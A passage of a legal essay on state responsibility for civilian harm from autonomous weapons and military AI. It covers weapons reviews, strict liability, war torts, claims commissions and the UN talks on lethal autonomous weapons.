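The proposal cannot do this by itself, because attribution establishes whose act the attack was, not whether the act broke a rule. Her 2022 article does not address this problem. Pacholska argued in 2022 that a breach of the principle of distinction requires some intent, and a gun has none. Her 2023 test depends on what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the available information. A court could try to apply this test to the data from the gun's sensors, but it is unclear whether the court should imagine a human officer studying the data or a well-made machine processing them. The duty to take precautions is no easier to apply, because it falls on the people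 who plan or decide upon an attack.

Treating the gun as an agent would make Alpha responsible without these difficulties only if aiming at civilians is a breach regardless of what anyone believed. If that rule applied to all attacks, states would also be responsible for their soldiers' reasonable mistakes, which is a far larger change than the "minor tweak" Pacholska has in mind.

### Decisions made before deployment

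Officials make many of the important decisions about a weapon long before a commander receives it. They choose what it should do, which data to train it on, how to test it and whether to buy it. Boutin argues that these decisions can make a state responsible in two ways. They can be the human conduct behind a violation on the battlefield, as when a ministry adopts a system without checking its reliability and that system later causes an unlawful attack. They can also breach duties that apply before anyone uses the weapon. Then the state may be responsible even if the weapon never harms anyone, because state responsibility requires a breach but not necessarily damage. Attribution is simple in both cases, since ministries and armed forces are organs of the state.

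Boutin bases the earlier duties partly on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them. She infers that a state must build its legal obligations into an AI system from the start and throughout its design, training and testing, which she calls "compliance by design". She accepts that some rules, such as distinction and proportionality, may not be possible to turn into code. If a system cannot comply with a rule on its own, the state has to stop the project or redesign it so that people are sufficiently involved, and continuing regardless would be a failure of diligence.

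The same approach applies to weapons a state buys. The state must seek information from the supplier and test the product itself, and it cannot use the technology's complexity or commercial secrecy as an excuse. Suppose Alpha bought its gun from a company that refused to describe the training data, then installed it without testing whether it could tell refugees from attackers. On Boutin's account, Alpha would have breached its duties before the villagers left their homes.

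Article 36 of Additional Protocol I more specifically requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Boutin argues that this duty covers some AI systems that are not weapons, including those that help people choose targets, because they can be a "means or method of warfare". This matters because an army can use such a system in thousands of decisions without ever classifying it as a weapon.

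Reviewing a learning system is difficult, however. Boutin cites an experiment in which an algorithm learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A reviewer who tested it only on similar photographs could have approved it without noticing the fault. If a weapon keeps learning after its review, the version in use is also no longer the one reviewed. Boutin therefore calls for continued monitoring as well as testing, auditing and certification. *Accountability* (2020), a chapter in a book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, also describes weapons reviews as a valuable form of accountability in advance, while noting the technical challenges for reviewers.

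Castel and Castel consider Article 36 insufficient and call it "self-enforcing" because each state reviews its own weapons. A claimant may therefore struggle to find out what the reviewers knew. As a treaty rule, Article 36 also does not bind states outside the Protocol, such as Israel and the United States. Boutin's broader duty of compliance by design is her interpretation of general obligations that do not mention AI.

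Even so, responsibility for these earlier decisions removes much of the unfairness that troubles Pacholska. If the reviewers missed a design fault that proper tests would have revealed, the wrongful conduct was theirs, and the state is responsible even though the commander did nothing wrong and nobody treats the weapon as an agent. But the breach may be narrower. A defective review breaches the duty to review, and a claimant who wants to hold the state responsible for the deaths has to connect the review to the attack.

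This approach does not help when everyone was careful. If the state designed and reviewed the weapon diligently, the commander used it as tested, and it still killed civilians because of an error nobody could have foreseen, there may be no breach at any stage. Strict liability, which makes an actor liable for harm from a hazardous activity even without fault, would cover such a case. Boutin thinks states should discuss it for military AI, but notes it would require new rules. Pacholska suggests research into whether the strict liability of animal owners, found in many national legal systems, could be the model for a general principle about states and their objects. Such a rule would be better than treating weapons as agents, because the state would answer for the harm without anyone having to attribute beliefs to a weapon or decide whether it acted in an official capacity.

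### Systems that several states or organisations use

Several states may contribute to one attack. In one of Boutin's examples, one state's AI system proposes targets that still need checking, and its coalition partner attacks them without adequate human approval. The partner is responsible for its own attack. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the state that supplied the targets may also be responsible for aiding it, but only if it knew of the wrongful conduct, for instance because the same targeting mistakes kept happening. A state that supplies a system and does not yet know how its partner uses it would therefore not be responsible under Article 16, although it may have breached its own duties when it developed the system.

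International organisations raise a similar problem. According to the Asser Institute (2023), Pacholska's chapter "Many Hands in the Black Box" examined surveillance technology at NATO and at Frontex, the EU's border agency. She describes a "problem of many hands": so many people and bodies within an organisation may help to develop, buy and use an AI system that it is hard to say who is responsible for the harm it causes. She again proposes extending the concept of an agent, this time to equipment the organisation owns. If an AI system belonging to Frontex contributed to a wrongful act, Frontex could be responsible without anyone having to identify the official at fault. She also argues that surveillance drones should undergo a legal review that covers privacy, since these organisations are unlikely in the near future to use AI in ways that violate the rules on attacks.

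The proposal has a better basis here than it does for states, because the Court wrote its definition of an agent for an organisation, the UN. Its practical purpose is also clearer, which is to stop organisations from outsourcing their responsibilities. But the proposal depends on ownership. If a member state lends NATO a drone, or a contractor keeps ownership of the software and sells only its output, the organisation could benefit from the system without owning it. A claimant would then have to fall back on the conduct of the people who decided to use the system.

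## What state responsibility can and cannot do where criminal liability fails

In *Neither Criminal Nor Civil*, Pacholska described two ways to obtain accountability for the many unlawful attacks that prosecutors cannot bring to trial. One is to change the basic principles of international criminal law, and the other is to enforce the responsibility of states. She pursued the second, building on scholars who argue that the standards for convicting individuals have distorted the rules on attacks.

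The two kinds of responsibility differ in what they cover, what they require and what they can achieve:

| | Criminal liability of a person | Responsibility of a state |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Selected violations of IHL, normally committed with intent or knowledge | Every violation of IHL |
| Proof | The act and the accused's state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | A breach, and its attribution to the state |
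| Outcome | Punishment, usually prison | An end to the violation, and reparation |
| Forum | National and military courts, and international criminal tribunals | Mostly courts and commissions whose authority the state has accepted |

A claimant alleging state responsibility often does not have to prove which individual was behind an autonomous weapon's attack, since everyone involved usually acts for the same state. A prosecutor does, because a court convicts a particular person, and Kuwali points out in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* that it can be hard to trace who programmed, activated or authorised such an attack. The claimant still has to establish what happened, and the attacking state usually holds the sensor data and the records of any checks. Kuwali therefore recommends comprehensive logs of each weapon's design, testing and use.

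The remedies of state responsibility also suit some failures of AI better than criminal punishment does. A state responsible for a violation must make reparation and, where circumstances require, give assurances that it will not happen again. If faulty recognition software led to an unlawful attack, every unit with the same software could repeat the error. Imprisoning one officer would not fix the software, but a state that took its duty seriously would withdraw or repair it everywhere.

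### Individual blame, state accountability and "war torts"

Pacholska does not rank state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility, but other scholars do. Daniele Amoroso, an Italian international lawyer, gives priority to individual criminal responsibility. The main argument for this is deterrence. Under criminal law, the people who make decisions face the threat of prison. When a state pays compensation, it uses public money, and the officials who approved an unreliable weapon may lose nothing. A conviction also condemns the wrong in a way that compensation does not.

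Daniel Hammond argued in *Autonomous Weapons and the Problem of State Accountability* (2015) that states should be held accountable for the autonomous weapons they use. The state decides whether to acquire such weapons and sets the rules for their use. It can also afford to compensate victims, which an individual officer rarely can.

Neither side has much evidence about deterrence. Supporters of individual responsibility would have to show that courts can convict the people who controlled the outcome. Bo noted in 2025 that nobody had yet faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. She also cited studies of aviation accidents in which responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A court that treated commanders the same way would punish people for decisions they had not really made. Supporters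 of state accountability would have to show that a judgment or having to pay damages changes how armed forces choose and test their weapons, and there have been too few such judgments to tell.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed "war torts" as a third approach. In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which someone has to pay compensation even if they committed no crime. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, describe her proposal as a response to machines that carry out attacks but cannot form criminal intent. In 2016 Crootof applied the idea to serious violations of IHL by autonomous weapons. In 2022 she extended it to all weapons and to lawful attacks, so states would have to pay for civilian harm whether or not they had broken a rule.

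Crootof's later proposal, from 2022, would help people whom Pacholska's approach leaves without a remedy. If State Alpha's attack on the fleeing villagers was a reasonable mistake, Alpha committed no breach and owes them nothing. Under Crootof's proposal, it would have to pay their families anyway. States would need to agree to this new obligation, and those that fight most often would have the most to lose. Crootof would also have to show that paying for lawful harm would make armed forces more careful. A rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, although it could still be responsible for any violation.

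### Whether machine errors create a larger gap

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, questioned whether the accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons. In a 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, he observed that a soldier who attacks a vehicle in the genuine but mistaken belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime. The law treats the deaths as an accident, just as it would if a weapon had failed. Heller argued that the gap autonomous weapons create matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because machines, which feel no fear or anger and lack some human biases, should misidentify fewer targets.

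Bo replied to the article in a symposium that the journal published in 2025. She accepted that a gap already exists but denied that it is inevitable. Criminal law concentrates on intended harm, and governments often lack the will to deal with unintended harm. The way targeting is organised adds to the problem because an analyst can blame the commander for demanding an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander blames the intelligence. Bo expects AI to add more layers of blame-shifting. She therefore wants to rethink the main elements of criminal responsibility for war crimes, an option that Pacholska set aside.

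Bo also objected to counting human and machine errors separately. People label the training data and decide which patterns are suspicious. One targeting system treated frequent changes of telephone number as a sign that someone was a combatant. If such a system flags a civilian as a combatant and a hurried officer approves the attack, the error is both human and machine.

Her objection makes Heller's comparison difficult but not meaningless. One could compare whole armed forces before and after they adopt AI and count all the civilians they mistakenly attack, since the total matters as well as the error rate. Suppose AI cuts a force's misidentifications from two targets in a hundred to one. If it also enables the force to attack ten times as many targets, the force will make five times as many mistakes. Heller would have to show that the increase in attacks does not cancel out the gain in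 accuracy. Bo would have to show that a broader criminal law could hold careless planners and developers liable without convicting people who could not have known about the fault.

Pacholska agrees with Heller that the accountability gap is older than AI. But his comparison concerns criminal liability and does not settle what duties a state has. A state that skips a feasible check breaches its duty even if its machines make fewer errors than its soldiers.

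### Payments without admission

States often compensate victims without accepting that they broke the law. In 2016 US Central Command published its investigation of the strike on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, which had killed at least 42 people. It found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because the strike on the hospital was unintentional. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and nobody faced criminal charges. The United States offered condolence payments of about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. Such payments are *ex gratia*, meaning the payer acknowledges no legal duty to make them.

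Some scholars infer from this practice that states do not regard honest and reasonable mistakes as violations of IHL. Pacholska calls the argument "feeble", because states compensate for many obvious violations on the same basis. The Kunduz case supports her view, because the United States paid on that basis even though its own investigators had found violations.

An *ex gratia* payment may be better than years of litigation for a family that needs money quickly. But the state that carried out the attack decides who is paid and how much. The state also avoids a finding that would oblige it to prevent a repetition, and it does not have to disclose whether software contributed to the error.

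### Courts and claims commissions

Zigane explains that a state injured by a violation of IHL can invoke another state's responsibility under Article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility. Article 48 extends this right to every other state, because states owe compliance with the fundamental rules of IHL to the international community as a whole. Article 54 allows those other states to take "lawful measures" to end the breach. Zigane suggests that they could stop exporting autonomous weapons or their components, or restrict access to the digital infrastructure on which military AI runs.

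Governments seldom do so, which Zigane attributes to alliances, military ties and the profits of the arms trade. They also have few courts where they can bring a claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The Genocide Convention gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about genocide, which is why Ukraine and South Africa relied on it in their cases against Russia and Israel. The Geneva Conventions contain no similar clause. Victims who sue a foreign state in their own country's courts generally face state immunity, which protects a state from being sued over the acts of its armed forces.

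Warring states can create a special tribunal, as Eritrea and Ethiopia did in their peace agreement of December 2000. Their Claims Commission could issue binding decisions on claims by either government or its nationals against the other government for loss, damage or injury from violations of IHL or other international law. It did not have to identify a guilty individual. But it required clear and convincing evidence and concentrated on serious violations that were frequent or pervasive, so a claim over a single mistaken strike by an AI system might not have succeeded. In 2009 it awarded Ethiopia about $174 million and Eritrea about $164 million, but neither government is known to have paid.

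The European Court of Human Rights can hold a state responsible without a peace agreement. In July 2025, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, it held Russia responsible for widespread violations in Ukraine since 2014, including the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which killed 298 people. According to the student article *Redefining Jurisdiction and State Responsibility in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, two parts of the judgment make such claims easier. The Court had previously excluded active battlefields from its jurisdiction, but now held that Russia had obligations when it attacked places outside its control to take them over. It also drew conclusions against Russia from its persistent failure to cooperate. A court could do the same with a state that refused to hand over a targeting system's logs.

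The judgment is of limited use for military AI in general. The Court decides whether a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and uses IHL only to help interpret the Convention. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Convention, and Russia has not been one since September 2022. An isolated airstrike abroad may still fall outside the Court's jurisdiction. The Court also postponed its decision on compensation, citing negotiations over a separate claims process for Ukraine.

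That process has three planned parts: a register of damage, a claims commission and a compensation fund. By autumn 2025 the register had received more than forty thousand claims, but it covers only damage since 24 February 2022. In December 2025 more than thirty states and the European Union signed a convention to establish the commission, but 25 ratifications are needed before the commission can begin work. Russia takes no part, and governments have not agreed where the money will come from. The process would also be hard to copy for a case like State Alpha's. Russia's invasion was itself unlawful, so a claimant may not need to prove that a particular strike violated IHL. Alpha may be fighting a lawful war, so the villagers' case would depend on the details of one attack.

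Most of these procedures serve governments, and lawyers disagree about whether IHL gives individual victims a right to reparation. In *Beyond Retribution* (2024), Pacholska and Steven van de Put argued for reparations to individuals because they can help bring about peace. This gives governments a practical reason to include them in a peace agreement, but victims would still have to wait until the parties were ready to make one.

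### What a state can keep secret

A state can be legally responsible for an attack while revealing nothing about how its officials authorised the weapon. Malik and colleagues raise this objection about autonomous cyber weapons. They agree that a state is responsible for systems its military commands deploy. But the state could collect all the evidence needed to prove its responsibility and show none of it to its own parliament or public.

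They propose that a government notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive systems. The body could then question, in closed session, the staff who reviewed the system, since a false written summary is easier to produce than consistent false testimony. They examined six such bodies, including those of the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notification today. The laws that give these bodies access to secret material often exclude particular ongoing operations.

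The proposal would give legislators a chance to stop a dangerous system early, but it does little for foreign victims, who would see at most a redacted summary. Pacholska's 2023 test helps them more directly, because a state that cannot justify an attack on civilians loses the case. But a government that expects never to face a court has little reason to fear losing.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

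Governments have discussed these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems confirmed the basic rule that a state is responsible for each of its internationally wrongful acts, including those that involve such weapons. Pacholska presented her 2022 article as elaborating this premise.

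A later draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more specific. States would have to ensure individual accountability and maintain effective procedures for investigating incidents that may have violated IHL. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, which would keep Pacholska's fully autonomous weapons out of use. But the investigations would be internal, and the draft included no right to compensation for victims. Commenting on this draft in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Pacholska's argument shows that this claim is too broad for states, which can be responsible precisely because a commander gave up control.

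A further draft in July 2026 required the operation of such weapons to be traceable and explainable. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep this provision, which would help a claimant reconstruct an attack. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair listed responsibility and accountability among the agreed subjects. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, including the deletion of important paragraphs.

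The agreed text is also legally weak. Before its adoption, Türkiye declared that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require anyone to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Even so, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

When the parties met in November, they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the agreement left open whether any future measures would be binding. The Convention's parties decide by consensus,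 so a single state can block a treaty, and some observers now want states to consider negotiating elsewhere.
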